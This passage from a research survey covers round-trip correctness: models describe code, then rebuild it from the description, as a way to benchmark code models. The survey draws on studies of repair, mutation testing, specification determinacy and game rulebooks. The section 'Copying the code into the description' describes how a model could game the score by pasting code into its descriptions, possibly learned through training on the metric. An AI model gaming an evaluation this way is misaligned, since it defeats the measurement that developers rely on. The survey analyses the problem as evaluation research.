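| PaLM 2-S+ | 29.3% | 10.6% | 3.3 | 7.3% |
| PaLM 2-S* | 37.6% | 18.3% | 9.8 | 8.5% |
| Gemini Nano 2 | 33.4% | 18.9% | 3.7 | 15.2% |
| StarCoder2 15B | 46.3% | 31.7% | 20.7 | 11.0% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 63.4% | 34.8% | 19.6 | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 75.6% | 40.2% | 30.4 | 9.8% |

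These models are from 2023 and early 2024. The two Gemini models did equally well without a description, presumably because names like `is_palindrome` were enough for the easier problems. Gemini Pro gained almost 20 points from its own descriptions, while the much smaller Nano gained fewer than four. Nano may have written worse descriptions, been worse at using them, or both. Allamanis and colleagues call lift only a weak measure of the ability to describe code.

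RTC was also much lower than pass@1 for every model. Allamanis and colleagues point out that the original HumanEval specifications include input and output examples, which the models were not told to include in their descriptions, and that the description step adds errors. The 128-character limit probably lowered RTC too, since a function with several special cases is hard to describe in so little space.

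A score can be hard to interpret without a measurement of lift. *RTL-BenchLS* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies round trips to chip designs in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. In one task, which closely resembles the procedure above, a model describes a block of a design and then has to regenerate that block from the description and the surrounding code. Eight models scored between 21.9% and 28.2%. Llama 3.3 had the highest score, but it scored only 2.6% when it had to rebuild whole designs from its own descriptions. The models may have relied mostly on the surrounding code in the block task, but the results include no score for an empty description, so the lift is unknown.

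### Scores on 58 software projects

HumanEval consists of short exercises, and Allamanis and colleagues wanted to know how models do on ordinary software. They collected 77 open-source Python projects whose tests all passed and sampled regions of 32 to 384 characters that the tests execute. Then they deleted each region and ran the tests again. For about 40% of the regions, the results didn't change, so they discarded those regions, because any replacement would have passed. They aimed for 100 regions per project and dropped projects that had fewer than 80.

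This left 58 projects and a reported 5,961 samples, although 58 projects with 100 regions each would give 5,800. The models received at most 1,024 characters of surrounding code.

The scores of Gemini Nano 2 and Gemini Pro varied widely between projects. Both did very well on TheAlgorithms, a collection of textbook algorithms written for teaching. The lowest scores were on jedi, a library that analyses Python code for autocompletion. Familiarity may explain some of the gap, since versions of textbook algorithms are common online. A library like jedi also has many parts that depend on one another, so 1,024 characters of context will often leave out definitions that a region relies on.

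The average lift was 7.0 points for Nano and 21.5 for Pro, slightly higher than on HumanEval, so descriptions seem to matter at least as much in ordinary projects as in exercises with revealing function names.

The two models' scores per project had a correlation of 0.75, so a project that was hard for one was usually, but not always, hard for the other. With about 100 regions per project, chance can move a score by several points, so some of the disagreement will be noise. Still, the variation supports Allamanis and colleagues' main argument for RTC, that a good HumanEval score is a poor predictor of how a model will do on a particular kind of software. The maintainer of a project with good tests can use RTC to measure a model's performance on that project directly, without writing specifications.

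### Round trips for edits

Programmers change existing code more often than they write new code, so Allamanis and colleagues also adapted RTC to editing. The model sees the old and new versions of a piece of code and describes the change. Then it gets only the old version and the description and has to produce the new version.

They tried this on 1,000 edits from CodeReviewer, a dataset that pairs GitHub edits with the review comments that prompted them. They had no tests for these edits, so an attempt counted as a success only if it reproduced the new version exactly. Gemini Pro succeeded in 12.9% of attempts and Nano in 5.2%. When the description was replaced with "Edit.", both scored about half a percent, because an edit can rarely be guessed from the old code alone.

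Exact match is a harsh criterion because an edit with the right behaviour fails if the model names a variable differently. Long edits are also at a disadvantage. For Nano, the average length was 303 characters when an attempt matched and 454 when none did. BLEU would be worse because a model can score highly by returning the old code unchanged. Pro (73.7) and Nano (72.3) had almost the same BLEU score.

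Allamanis and colleagues argue that RTC is more reliable here than comparing the descriptions with the reviewers' comments, since those comments are often vague or off the point. In one case a reviewer asked the programmer to check whether another program had finished, but the recorded edit replaced "localhost" with "127.0.0.1". All three of Gemini Pro's descriptions mentioned the address and led to the exact edit, yet their average BLEU score against the comment was below 2 out of 100. On average, however, the human comments were quite good instructions, and Gemini Pro reproduced 19.4% of the edits from them, more than from its own descriptions. This comparison somewhat disadvantages the model, because its descriptions were sampled at a high temperature.

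### One score for two steps

When a round trip fails, the score does not show whether the description or the new code was at fault. Somers had already raised this objection about machine translation. Allamanis and colleagues chose to use one model for both steps rather than separate models, because a model that codes well would look worse than it should if it had to work from another model's poor descriptions. Using one model also favours models that do both jobs well.

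To compare only the descriptions, it makes more sense to keep the second model fixed. In *SONAR*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) had eleven models describe 500 Python functions and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to rebuild the code every time, so that differences in score would come from the descriptions. They generated inputs automatically instead of running existing tests, and counted how often the original and rebuilt code returned the same output. The average score was 0.88 for Gemini's own descriptions, 0.87 for those of the much larger Kimi K2.5 and 0.82 for those of Phi-3.5 Mini, which has only 3.8 billion parameters.

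Function names may help explain the surprisingly small gap. Gemini received each function's name and parameters along with the description, and Dristi and Dwyer did not correct for what it could do with those alone. Gemini may also have had an advantage with descriptions it wrote itself.

There is good evidence that better descriptions get higher scores. Dristi and Dwyer independently judged which description was more correct in each of 100 pairs. They agreed on 84 pairs, and in 96% of those the description they preferred had the higher score. This figure excludes the pairs on which they disagreed or were unsure, which were presumably harder. Descriptions with higher scores were also more useful for other tasks. The score's rank correlation was 0.41 with success at writing tests from the description, and 0.59 with success at writing a correct program when the goal was speed.

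But a successful trip does not prove that the text in the middle was right. In another version of their task, Wang and colleagues had models describe circuits in Python or C instead of English, so that the descriptions could be run. The rebuilt circuits matched the originals more often than these programs did, so the models must sometimes have recovered the correct circuit from a program that was wrong or did not run. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models used the program as a rough outline and filled in the rest. A model could do the same with a faulty English description, and the trip would succeed even though the description would mislead a person who read it.

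### Weak tests

RTC also depends on the quality of the tests. Suppose the only test for the runner-up function uses the list [4, 9, 7]. Deleting the middle line makes the function crash and the test fail, so the region passes the filter that removed 40% of the others. But the version without `set` also returns 7, so all three descriptions would lead to passing code, and the region's score would be 1 instead of 1/3. The filter establishes that the tests detect missing code, which is much easier than detecting code that is slightly wrong.

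Dristi and Dwyer's automatically generated inputs are one way around this, but they require code that can run without the rest of its project. Most datasets that researchers use for code descriptions do not meet this requirement, so Dristi and Dwyer took their functions from coding benchmarks and similar collections. Their approach therefore loses one advantage of RTC, which works on lines from the middle of a large program.

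Digital circuits allow a stricter check. A circuit has a finite number of states, so a tool can in principle prove that two designs behave alike for every input, which no tool can do for programs in general. Wang and colleagues used commercial tools of this kind. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rebuilt 62.2% of 156 small designs from an older benchmark, VerilogEval, working from descriptions no longer than the code itself. It rebuilt 23.1% of the 420 designs in their own, harder collection, the best result among the eight models. The models date from 2024 to early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

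Failed round trips can also help improve the tests. *Round-Trip Mutation Testing* (Hamidi, Richter and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's mistranslations between code and its description as mutants, which are slightly altered copies of a program. If a mutant behaves differently from the original program but still passes the tests, the tests have a gap.

A change in behaviour may be an improvement. *Assessing the latent automated program repair capabilities of large language models* (Ruiz et al., 2025) explores round trips as a way to fix bugs, on the idea that translating code and then translating it back may remove the error. If the tests miss the bug, RTC gives the same score whether or not the model repairs it. Comparing outputs directly, as SONAR does, would count the repair as a failure.

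### Copying the code into the description

A model can get a perfect score by repeating the code in the description step instead of describing it, then copying it back in the generation step. Allamanis and colleagues consider this unlikely with ordinary training, but they warn that it could arise naturally if developers trained a model to maximize RTC.

Their limit on the length of descriptions only partly prevents copying. The regions in the 58-project study were between 32 and 384 characters long, so any region of up to 128 characters could be copied whole into its own description. For small edits, it is also unclear what would count as copying. In the "localhost" example, one of Gemini Pro's descriptions was an instruction to replace one address with the other, which describes the change well but also contains all the new text.

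Wang and colleagues take more precautions. A script checks the length of each description, and a language model checks whether it contains code from the original. When they allowed descriptions only half as long as the code, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 23.1% to 17.1%. A tight limit also removes details that a description needs even when it copies no code.

A milder form of copying already occurs without any training on the score. Dristi and Dwyer noticed that Gemini often describes a function step by step and reuses words from the code. This helps another model rebuild the function, but a reader learns little about the function's purpose. They had three models write nine programs from each description and measured how much the programs differed. If all nine are nearly the same, the description has probably dictated the details. A higher score means the description leaves more freedom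 in how to write the program, and most recent models scored between 0.25 and 0.50. Asking for descriptions without low-level detail, or showing a few examples, raised the scores by up to about 10 points and barely changed correctness, so the models did not need the extra detail to be accurate.

According to Wang and colleagues, the CodeV-R1 project uses round trips to filter the examples from which a model learns to write Verilog. This filter could favour descriptions that stay close to the code, since those are the easiest to translate back.

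### The dispute over accuracy

Min and colleagues conclude from IdentityChain that self-consistency is distinct from accuracy. Allamanis and colleagues reply that their own score follows accuracy closely. For the seven models in the HumanEval table, the correlation between RTC and pass@1 is 0.96 on both HumanEval and ARCADE, a set of data-analysis tasks. They take this as evidence that RTC can substitute for hand-written benchmarks. They argue that model size doesn't explain the correlation, because the three PaLM 2 models have the same number of parameters and still show the pattern, but three models are too few to be conclusive.

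The data from the two groups are actually similar. Min and colleagues did not calculate a correlation across models, but one can be calculated from their published scores. For the 13 models in their main table, pass@1 and SC₁ (self-consistency over one round trip) have a correlation of 0.94 on HumanEvalPlus and 0.95 on MBPP. Over five round trips, the correlation on HumanEvalPlus is 0.92. By the standard Allamanis and colleagues apply to RTC, IdentityChain's score also tracks accuracy.

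Min and colleagues based their conclusion on exceptions. On HumanEvalPlus, for example, StarChat-Beta had a higher pass@1 than the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama-Instruct (25.2% against 16.0%) but was less self-consistent over five trips (11.0% against 14.1%). Such exceptions can occur even when two measures are highly correlated, and RTC has them as well. On ARCADE, StarCoder2 had a slightly higher pass@1 than DeepSeek-Coder (25.4% against 24.8%) but a lower RTC score (12.1% against 15.1%).

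The correlations depend heavily on which models are compared. Both groups compared very weak models with much stronger ones, and almost any two measures of programming ability will agree about those. Among only the nine models in Min and colleagues' table with a pass@1 below 40%, the correlation between pass@1 and SC₁ falls from 0.94 to about 0.55. The ranking by Fang and colleagues shows the same pattern.

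The starting points differ too. RTC starts from code that passes its tests, so a model cannot score by repeating its own mistakes. In the second half of the trip, the model writes a program from a text and has to pass the tests, which is nearly the task that pass@1 measures, so the two scores are bound to correlate somewhat. IdentityChain ignores correctness, yet its correlation with accuracy is almost as high. The starting point therefore does little to explain the dispute, but it affects what a success means for a single program. RTC would count a wrong program like those GPT-4 preserved as a success only if the tests missed the error.

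Wang and colleagues tested six newer models on the same circuits both from human specifications and by round trip. The correlation between the two scores is 0.91 on VerilogEval but only 0.64 on RTLLM, another collection of circuits. GPT-4o scored highest on the RTLLM round trips, at 56%, although three other models scored higher than it did from the human specifications. One of those three, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 36% on the round trips. RTLLM has only 50 designs, so each counts for two percentage points, but the gap between the two models is still ten designs.

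## Where meaning is lost, and why larger tasks lose more

Round-trip scores measure how often a model changes a program's meaning, but not which part of the meaning it loses. In most published examples of failed trips, the model gets the program's main purpose right but loses a condition that matters only for some inputs. A short exercise may have one or two such conditions and a large program hundreds, so even a small risk of losing each one can make it unlikely that the model preserves all of a large program's meaning.

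### What descriptions leave out

Min and colleagues examined the chains that broke in IdentityChain and found that models often overlook cases the code handles without an explicit "else". Two of their programs search for a number with some property, such as being even, and return −1 if there is none. The models' descriptions of both programs omit the −1. A programmer working from these descriptions would have to guess what should happen when the search fails, and could reasonably choose "None" or an error.

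Descriptions also lose data types. One program checks that its three inputs are all integers, but its description mentions only three "numbers". The program rejects 2.5, but someone reading the description would have no reason to.

In other cases the prose was correct but the example inputs and outputs were wrong. A description of our program with `set` might ask for the second largest distinct value and then give 5 as the result for [5, 5, 3]. The program generated from this description cannot match both the prose and the example. Min and colleagues take these errors as evidence that the models could not reliably predict what code does when it runs. They counted such descriptions as wrong, although an earlier study had ignored mistakes in the examples.

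Allamanis and colleagues give a more detailed example from more-itertools, a Python library. The function `unique_in_window` goes through a sequence and returns each item unless the same item occurred among the last n. It keeps the last n items in `window` and records in `counts` how often each of them occurs there. The part that the model had to describe does the same as this code:

```python
if len(window) == n:
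    oldest = window[0]
    counts[oldest] -= 1
    if counts[oldest] == 0:
        del counts[oldest]
```

Gemini Pro's first description covers the inner steps accurately but leaves out the outer condition that they run only when the window is full. The code written from it removes an item from the window every time, so it crashes at the start, when the window is empty.

The second description includes the condition and led to code that passed the tests, though partly by luck. Its instruction to "discard the oldest element" led to code that removes that element from the window at once. The original code only reads the element, because the window drops it automatically when the next item arrives. The difference has no effect in this function but could in another. The third description wrongly identifies the newest item instead of the oldest.

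Allamanis and colleagues chose this example because it shows common errors. They report that descriptions often miss an important part of the logic, and that models tend to list low-level operations, especially for short pieces of code. The first description lists each step this way but omits the condition that everything else depends on.

### A check for duplicates that disappears

The program that o3-mini wrote for consecutive numbers, task 472 in MBPP, shows how a requirement can vanish over several loops. In the first loop, the program made two comparisons, equivalent to these:

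```python
length_fits = len(lst) == max(lst) - min(lst) + 1
no_gaps = set(lst) == set(range(min(lst), max(lst) + 1))
return length_fits and no_gaps
```

By the fifth loop, only the second comparison was left:

```python
return set(lst) == set(range(min(lst), max(lst) + 1))
```

For [1, 2, 2, 3], the first version compares 3 − 1 + 1 = 3 with the list's length, 4, and returns "false". The later version turns the list into the set {1, 2, 3}, finds no gap and returns "true".

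The comparison with the length only rejects duplicates, since the other comparison already finds every gap. This requirement is easy to miss in a description because the code has no explicit reference to duplicates and the length comparison looks like a second check for gaps. The specification for the fifth loop requires "an unbroken sequence of consecutive integers" between the minimum and the maximum, and the last program is a reasonable implementation of that.

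Fang and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to classify 5,487 failures from the second loop onwards. It attributed 37.3% of them to descriptions that had lost or changed a requirement. For the other 62.7%, it rated the description as still matching the original task and attributed the failure to the program the model wrote from it. These figures suggest that generation is the weaker step, but they depend on how strictly GPT-5.2 assessed the descriptions. Fang and colleagues themselves call the fifth specification above equivalent to the original. If GPT-5.2 was equally lenient, some of the failures it attributed to generation began in the description.

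Even a faithful description can make the next step harder. Fang and colleagues collected rewordings that had caused several models to fail, removed those that clearly changed the task, and tried the remaining 46 on 30 strong models. In the worst case, 18 of the 30 solved the original task but failed the reworded one. Often the rewording prescribed a method. For example, a request for the largest sum became a request to use Kadane's algorithm, a standard way to find the run of consecutive numbers with the largest sum. Other rewordings replaced plain language with mathematical notation.

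Some of the rewordings probably changed the meaning more than Fang and colleagues assume. They treat "remove uneven elements" and "extract even integers" as logically equivalent, but if a list also contains a word, removing the odd numbers keeps the word, while extracting the even integers drops it. The 46 rewordings were also selected because they were known to cause problems, so they do not show how often rewording does harm. For one task, the new text caused eight models to fail but helped six others to succeed.

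### The pull towards the usual program

Sometimes a model describes what the code was probably meant to do rather than what it does. GPT-3.5 did this in IdentityChain when a function's name contradicted its code. Ruiz et al. try to use this tendency to repair bugs. They argue that models favour patterns that are frequent in their training data, and that these patterns are mostly free of bugs. A bug is an unusual detail, so translating the code into English and back may replace it with the usual code.

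In one of their examples, a Java method called `compare` takes two arrays, `game` and `guess`. Because of a bug, it divides each number by its counterpart:

```java
result[i] = Math.floorDiv(game[i], guess[i]);
```

The model's description says that the method returns the difference between the two arrays. From this description the model wrote:

```java
result[i] = Math.abs(game[i] - guess[i]);
```

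The bug is gone, but the description was false because it described what the code should have done. Anyone who read it to find out what the code did would have had no reason to look for a bug. The description doesn't mention absolute values, so the generation step must have added that detail. That step also received the method's name and parameters, and the model may have recognized the exercise from them.

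Ruiz et al. tested nine models on four collections of Java bugs. For each bug, a model wrote five descriptions and then five programs from each description. The bug counted as repaired if at least one of the 25 programs passed all the tests. GPT-4 had these results:

| Collection | Bugs | Repaired by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval-Java | 164 | 100 (61%) |
| QuixBugs | 40 | 27 (68%) |
| Defects4J 1.2 | 130 | 17 (13%) |
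| Defects4J 2.0 | 89 | 7 (8%) |

Ruiz et al. checked the HumanEval-Java repairs by hand and found a correct one for 97 of the 100 bugs. Across all four collections, round trips also fixed 46 bugs that models trained specifically for repair had missed. Those models had at most 6.7 billion parameters, so some of the advantage may come from GPT-4's greater ability.

HumanEval-Java and QuixBugs consist of short exercises, while the Defects4J bugs come from real projects. Ruiz et al. point to the greater complexity of the real code. Another likely reason is that the usual solution to an exercise is nearly always correct, whereas real software often has to do something unusual. In that case, a model's tendency toward the usual solution can remove a requirement and leave the bug in place.

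Chance also plays a large part. StarCoderBase, an open model with 15.5 billion parameters, repaired 52 of the HumanEval-Java bugs in at least one of ten runs, but only 16 in all ten.

Round trips through another programming language repaired at most 5 of the 164 bugs on average. Ruiz et al. suggest that translation between similar languages is too literal and preserves the bug. This is plausible, but they tested these round trips only with small, older models, not with GPT-4. Two of the small models were also tested with round trips through English, and they repaired only slightly more bugs that way. PLBART repaired three bugs through English and none through C#, while CodeT5 repaired four through English and one through C#.

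### Mistranslations as artificial bugs

Hamidi and colleagues, by contrast, want programs to come back changed, because they use the changed programs as mutants. These changes resemble mistakes made by a programmer who misunderstood the specification, which are hard to imitate by swapping a plus for a minus.

One example is a function called `make_comment`, which turns text into a Python comment. It puts a space after the "#" unless the text starts with a space or one of the characters `!:#'%`. The model's description says that some punctuation is exempt but not which characters, so the new program exempts `-`, `=` and `*` instead. For the text "!note", the original returns "#!note" and the new program returns "# !note".

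Hamidi and colleagues took 40 methods with real bugs from five Python projects and had GPT-4o-mini produce ten mutants of each. They asked the model for either a broad description of the method's purpose or a precise one with implementation details. In two further variants, the model also deliberately changed some words in the description before writing the mutant.

Even with precise descriptions and no deliberate changes, only 2% of the new programs gave the same results as the original on every test. About a third crashed, and the rest ran but behaved differently. These results are much worse than the scores on short exercises, but they overstate how badly the model translates, because they exclude exact copies of the original and the model wrote each method without seeing the rest of the project. GPT-4o-mini is also a small model from 2024. Still, most of these methods come from ordinary,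 widely used software, and a description of a single method was rarely enough to rebuild it.

To find out whether the mutants are useful, Hamidi and colleagues simulated a programmer who adds tests one at a time, choosing each because it detects another mutant. They then counted how often these tests also exposed the real bug. With only 4 tests, those chosen using round-trip mutants detected about 4.3 times as many bugs as those chosen using conventional mutants, and with 30 tests about 1.7 times as many. Beyond about 42 tests, those chosen using conventional mutants detected more, eventually reaching 74.5% of the bugs, compared with 44.6% for round-trip mutants.

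Many of the round-trip mutants were redundant. Hamidi and colleagues counted a mutant as distinct if no other mutant failed the same set of tests, and by this measure about 20% of the round-trip mutants were distinct, compared with 38% of the conventional ones. A model that translates the same method ten times evidently tends to make similar mistakes. Having the model deliberately change the description did not help. Its accidental errors were more useful than its intentional ones, since the best results came from precise descriptions that it had not altered.

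### Choices that a specification leaves open

Generation can change a program's behaviour even if the model misreads nothing, because a specification settles only some choices. Grynets, Kostetskyi and Lyashkevych (2026), in *Measuring What a Specification Determines*, give this idea a formal definition. A specification S determines a decision δ if all implementations that conform to S resolve it in the same way:

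M(δ) = M′(δ) for all implementations M and M′ that conform to S

The determinacy of S is the share of relevant decisions it determines. For example, a bare request for the second largest number doesn't determine how to handle repeats.

Nobody can inspect all conforming implementations, so Grynets and colleagues estimate determinacy from how often different models make the same decision. The models might agree even without a specification, so the researchers gave the same models the same tasks with the full specification, with part of it, and with none.

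The tasks were to move 75 pieces of code from Oracle to PostgreSQL, two database systems with different dialects. The specification consisted of 18 documents on matters such as data types and error handling. The partial version was originally an accident: it contained the documents on data but not those on procedures, although most of the code was procedural. With two models, the results were:

| Specification | Code that PostgreSQL accepted | Agreement between the models |
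|---|---|---|
| None | 72.0% | 83.2% |
| Partial | 87.5% | 72.6% |
| Full | 97.3% | 79.7% |

The full specification helped the models write code that PostgreSQL would accept, but it barely raised agreement among three models, from 83.1% to 83.8%. The models already shared so many habits that there was little disagreement left to remove, and when the specification prescribed something they would not have done anyway, they often ignored it. When one rule listed several options instead of specifying one, agreement on that decision fell from 89% to 52%.

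The low agreement with the partial specification suggests that an incomplete text can be worse for consistency than no text. The evidence is modest, because the drop is 10.6 points and Grynets and colleagues estimate from repeated identical runs that differences below about 8 points on 75 tasks could be noise.

More of the code loaded when the model had the specification, but the data it produced was no more accurate. Grynets and colleagues used a separate set of 20 programs to compare the resulting rows with those from a live Oracle database. The same number of checks matched with the specification as without it, 19 of 42. The specification changed only how the other checks failed, with fewer wrong rows and more missing tables or other objects.

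One rule made the results worse. The rule was to use PostgreSQL's native arrays for Oracle collections, which the models mostly did anyway. But the table of type conversions contained an example, and the models copied its form. They switched from the valid declaration they had written without the specification, `CREATE DOMAIN ... AS TEXT[]`, to `CREATE TYPE ... AS VARCHAR(100)[]`, which PostgreSQL rejects. Invalid declarations rose from 0 to 10. If the code had been checked only against the specification, this would have counted as an improvement.

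The position of a rule mattered as well. Grynets and colleagues placed one rule about text parameters in different parts of a document without changing its wording:

| Position of the rule | Parameters that followed it |
|---|---|
| Absent | 19% |
| In a paragraph at the end | 23% |
| In the main table | 42% |
| In both places | 34% |

Almost all of the effect came from one of the two models. The other followed the rule 3% to 6% of the time, wherever the rule appeared. So a round trip can lose a requirement that the description states correctly, because the model gives little weight to that part of the text.

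### How small losses add up

Suppose that a specification has k rules and that each of them survives a round trip with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that all of them survive is then pᵏ. With p = 0.99, the results are:

| Number of rules | Probability that all survive, if losses are independent | Possible range if they are not |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 to 0.99 |
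| 50 | 0.61 | 0.50 to 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0 to 0.99 |

A model that loses one rule in a hundred would look almost perfect on exercises with two or three rules, but it would lose at least one rule in most programs with 100. To preserve all 100 rules nine times out of ten, it would have to keep each rule with a probability of about 0.999. A board game with many special moves can easily have dozens of rules, and business software can have thousands.

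The last column shows how much the chance of a clean trip depends on whether rules are lost independently. The chance is 0.99 at one extreme, where all 100 rules survive or fail together, for instance because they all rest on one definition, and 0 at the other, where every trip loses exactly one rule, a different one each time. The average number of lost rules is 1 in both cases.

A similar effect occurs in long calculations that involve no ordinary language. RoundTripCodeEval, the benchmark from *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?*, gives a model the code of a compression algorithm and an input, and the model has to work out the output without running the code. It also has to recover the input from the output, and sometimes it sees only the code for the opposite direction. The simplest of the four algorithms, run-length encoding, replaces "aaab" with a list of counts, three for "a" and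 then one for "b", and a single wrong count makes the answer wrong.

On this algorithm, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's answers were on average 84% similar to the correct ones, but only 20% were exactly right. Compounding errors would produce roughly this result. If an answer had 20 counts, each independently right with probability 0.92, about 19% of answers would have no errors. On Huffman coding, which requires counting the symbols, building a tree and then deriving a code for each symbol, none of the 15 models encoded a single input correctly. The best of them, QwQ-32B, could decode some inputs, because the code for each symbol is already given when decoding.

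Further training on step-by-step records of running code helped QwQ-32B with the other three algorithms but left its score on Huffman encoding at zero. Asking models to review their own answers brought gains mainly in the first round. These gains may be overstated, because the procedure stopped as soon as an answer was correct, so a model had no chance to spoil a correct answer by revising it.

The models in this benchmark have only 1 to 33 billion parameters, and much stronger ones now exist. But the results show that when a task is long enough and allows no mistakes, answers can look nearly right and still almost always contain an error.

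### Where independence fails

The simple formula underestimates how many chains survive repeated trips, because most of the chains that broke in IdentityChain broke on the first trip. If every later trip had carried the same independent risk as the first, only 42% of GPT-4's chains on HumanEvalPlus and 6% of GPT-3.5's would have lasted five trips. The actual figures were 76% and 50%.

Rules also differ in how likely they are to survive. Suppose that 90 of 100 rules are conventional and each survives with probability 0.999, while the other 10 are unusual and each survives with probability 0.9. The average is still about 0.99, and the chance that all 100 survive is 0.32, close to the earlier result. But the unusual rules account for nearly all of the risk. The chance that all 90 conventional rules survive is 0.91, while the chance that all 10 unusual ones do is 0.35. Someone with little time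 to check should therefore start with the requirements that depart from common practice.

The formula also leaves out interactions between rules. A program may follow each of two rules correctly on its own but handle them wrongly when both apply at once. Ten rules form 45 pairs, and 100 rules form 4,950. Most pairs never conflict, but the number of possible conflicts grows much faster than the number of rules.

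Independence matters again when people use a second model to check the first. If each model loses a rule with probability 0.01 and their errors are independent, both lose it in only 1 case in 10,000. But Knight and Leveson found in a 1986 experiment, cited by Grynets and colleagues, that programs written separately by different people still tended to fail on the same inputs. Language models have even more in common, since they learn from much of the same text. If two models are both biased towards the usual program, they will tend to drop the same unusual rule, and comparing their programs will show no difference.

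## Checking written rules by playing the program

Comparing two models' programs can miss an error if the models share a bias, so someone eventually has to compare a program with the text itself. For an interactive program, the most direct way is a playthrough, which means running the program from start to finish and comparing what happens with the written rules. Most of the evidence on playthroughs comes from games.

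### Why games suit this test

A game's rulebook is an unusually demanding specification because people who have never seen the game must be able to set it up, make legal moves and agree on who has won without asking the designer. Anyone who understands the rulebook can play the program and judge whether it follows the rules, without reading the code.

Games also allow errors that a short exercise does not, such as a function that takes one input and returns the second largest number. A game passes through many states, and earlier moves affect what is legal later. In chess, a player may castle only if the king and the rook have not moved yet, so the board position alone is not enough to tell whether a program is right to allow it. A program can also run correctly for an hour and then fail to end the game when somebody wins.

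### The manual check of gg-bench

Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, built gg-bench to test models on games not in their training data. They had OpenAI's o1 write 1,000 rulebooks for two-player games and then a Python program for each. The rulebooks average about 1,900 tokens and the programs about 127 lines.

Several filters then removed games that were unsuitable for a benchmark:

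- games whose set of possible moves was too large
- programs that crashed, including when random players chose only from the program's own list of valid moves
- games that took more than 100 moves or an hour and a half in a trial with GPT-4o-mini, or that produced too many errors
- games in which no trained agent could beat another more than 80% of the time

This left 126 games. None of the filters compares a program with its rulebook, and Verma and colleagues cite IdentityChain as evidence that models can fail to keep the two consistent. They therefore picked 10 games at random, annotated the rulebooks, read the code and played the games themselves. They judged all 10 programs correct.

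In *Divide and Conquer*, one of the 10, players take turns dividing a shared number by one of its prime factors. The program has a fixed list of primes that stops at 50, so it could fail if the shared number were very large. Verma and colleagues still count the game as correct, partly because the description of possible moves that players receive mentions the list.

### What 10 out of 10 supports

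Suppose that a share q of the games is unfaithful to the rulebooks. The probability that 10 randomly chosen games are all faithful is then (1 − q)¹⁰. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on q:

(1 − q)¹⁰ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

If more than 26% of the games were unfaithful, a clean sample of 10 would occur less than 5% of the time, so the check makes such rates implausible. A rate of one in five would still fit the result quite well. Because the sample came from only 126 games, the bound is slightly lower, at 31 games or 25%. If the fixed list of primes counts as an error, 9 of the 10 games are correct and the upper bound rises to 39%.

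A larger sample would tighten the bound a lot. The bound would be about 10% if 30 out of 30 games were correct, and about 5% if 59 out of 59 were.

The calculation also assumes that the checkers would notice every error. If they missed one unfaithful game in five, the bound for 10 clean games would rise from 26% to 32%. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on 50 generated card games with betting, suggests that checkers are likely to miss some errors. Eight model auditors and the researchers compared every rulebook with its program and found no errors in the programs. Later checks found one error, which had affected about 1% of the matches. Of the 50 rulebooks, 34 left out or misstated a detail, such as the fact that the winner of an auction swaps a random card rather than a chosen one.

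### What the filters removed

The 26% applies only to games that survived the filters. In early trials, Verma and colleagues found that programs often applied moves or checked win conditions incorrectly, so that games never ended. This is why they added the time limit. The filters also changed the mix of games:

| Type of game | Share of the 1,000 games | Share of the 126 games | Survival rate implied by these shares |
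|---|---|---|---|
| Combat | 31.1% | 9.4% | about 4% |
| Number | 20.3% | 36.7% | about 23% |

Verma and colleagues suspect that combat games were harder to describe and implement because their conditions for winning and losing are more complicated. If so, the group from which they drew the 10 games they checked already had few of the hardest rulebooks.

But a rejected game may still have been faithful to its rulebook. A game of pure chance could match its rulebook perfectly and fail the last filter, since no agent would win it 80% of the time. We therefore can't estimate how often o1 writes an unfaithful program from the 874 rejections. That would require checking a random sample of the original 1,000 games.

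### When players read the text and the code decides who wins

In gg-bench, the model under test reads the rulebook, the current state of the game and a list of valid moves. Its opponent is an agent that learned by playing against itself in the program, without seeing the rulebook. The program determines who wins, so if it differs from the rulebook, only the agent has learned the rules that are enforced.

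One of the games, *Prime Claim*, shows how this could affect a result. Players take turns claiming the numbers from 1 to 25. A prime adds its value to the player's score, while a composite number adds its value but also gives the sum of its factors to the opponent. If the program left out the opponent's points, the trained agent would learn that 24 is an excellent choice, while a model that correctly followed the written rules would avoid it and lose as a result.

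The list of valid moves prevents some of these problems, since the model cannot choose a move that the program rejects, but it does not help with errors in scoring or in deciding the winner. Verma and colleagues confirmed that every game is beatable, and their stronger agents won 91% of the time against the benchmark's opponents. But those agents had learned from the program too, so their success does not show that someone with only the rulebook can win.

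The best model, o1, won 36% of its games, and GPT-4o won 9%. Unfaithful programs may account for some of the losses, but nobody has measured how many.

In GENSTRAT, two models play each other with the same rulebook and then swap seats, so an error in the text affects both. When Shadarevian and colleagues reran 542 matches with corrected rulebooks and programs, the models made the same decisions as before 84% to 94% of the time, slightly less than the 88% to 97% when they answered an identical prompt twice. No model changed tiers in the ranking.

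### 108 board games played by hand

Verma and colleagues checked games that had already passed several filters, but in *Boardwalk*, Becker, de Oliveira and colleagues (2025) played every program their models wrote. They asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o to implement 12 board games in Python from written rules. Six of the games are well known, such as chess and checkers, and six are obscure, such as Kharebga and Unashogi.

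Each model wrote three programs for every game: one written freely, one that had to fit the researchers' own framework for board games, and one that adapted the free version to that framework. The researchers ran each of the 108 programs, checked the starting board and played at least one ordinary round by hand.

| Model | Error-free | Playable, with errors | Unplayable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20 (56%) | 16 (44%) | 0 |
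| GPT-4o | 12 (33%) | 10 (28%) | 14 (39%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10 (28%) | 14 (39%) | 12 (33%) |
| All | 42 (39%) | 40 (37%) | 26 (24%) |

A filter that removed only the unplayable programs would have left 82, and almost half of those had errors. It would not have removed any of Claude's 16 faulty programs.

Some of the errors come from the framework rather than from misread rules. When the models could write freely, 19 of 36 programs were error-free, compared with 10 of 36 when they had to use the framework from the start. Still, most of the recorded errors concern the game itself. The table counts each type at most once per program:

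| Type of error | Programs |
|---|---|
| Illegal moves allowed or legal moves refused | 34 |
| Game ends wrongly or names the wrong winner | 29 |
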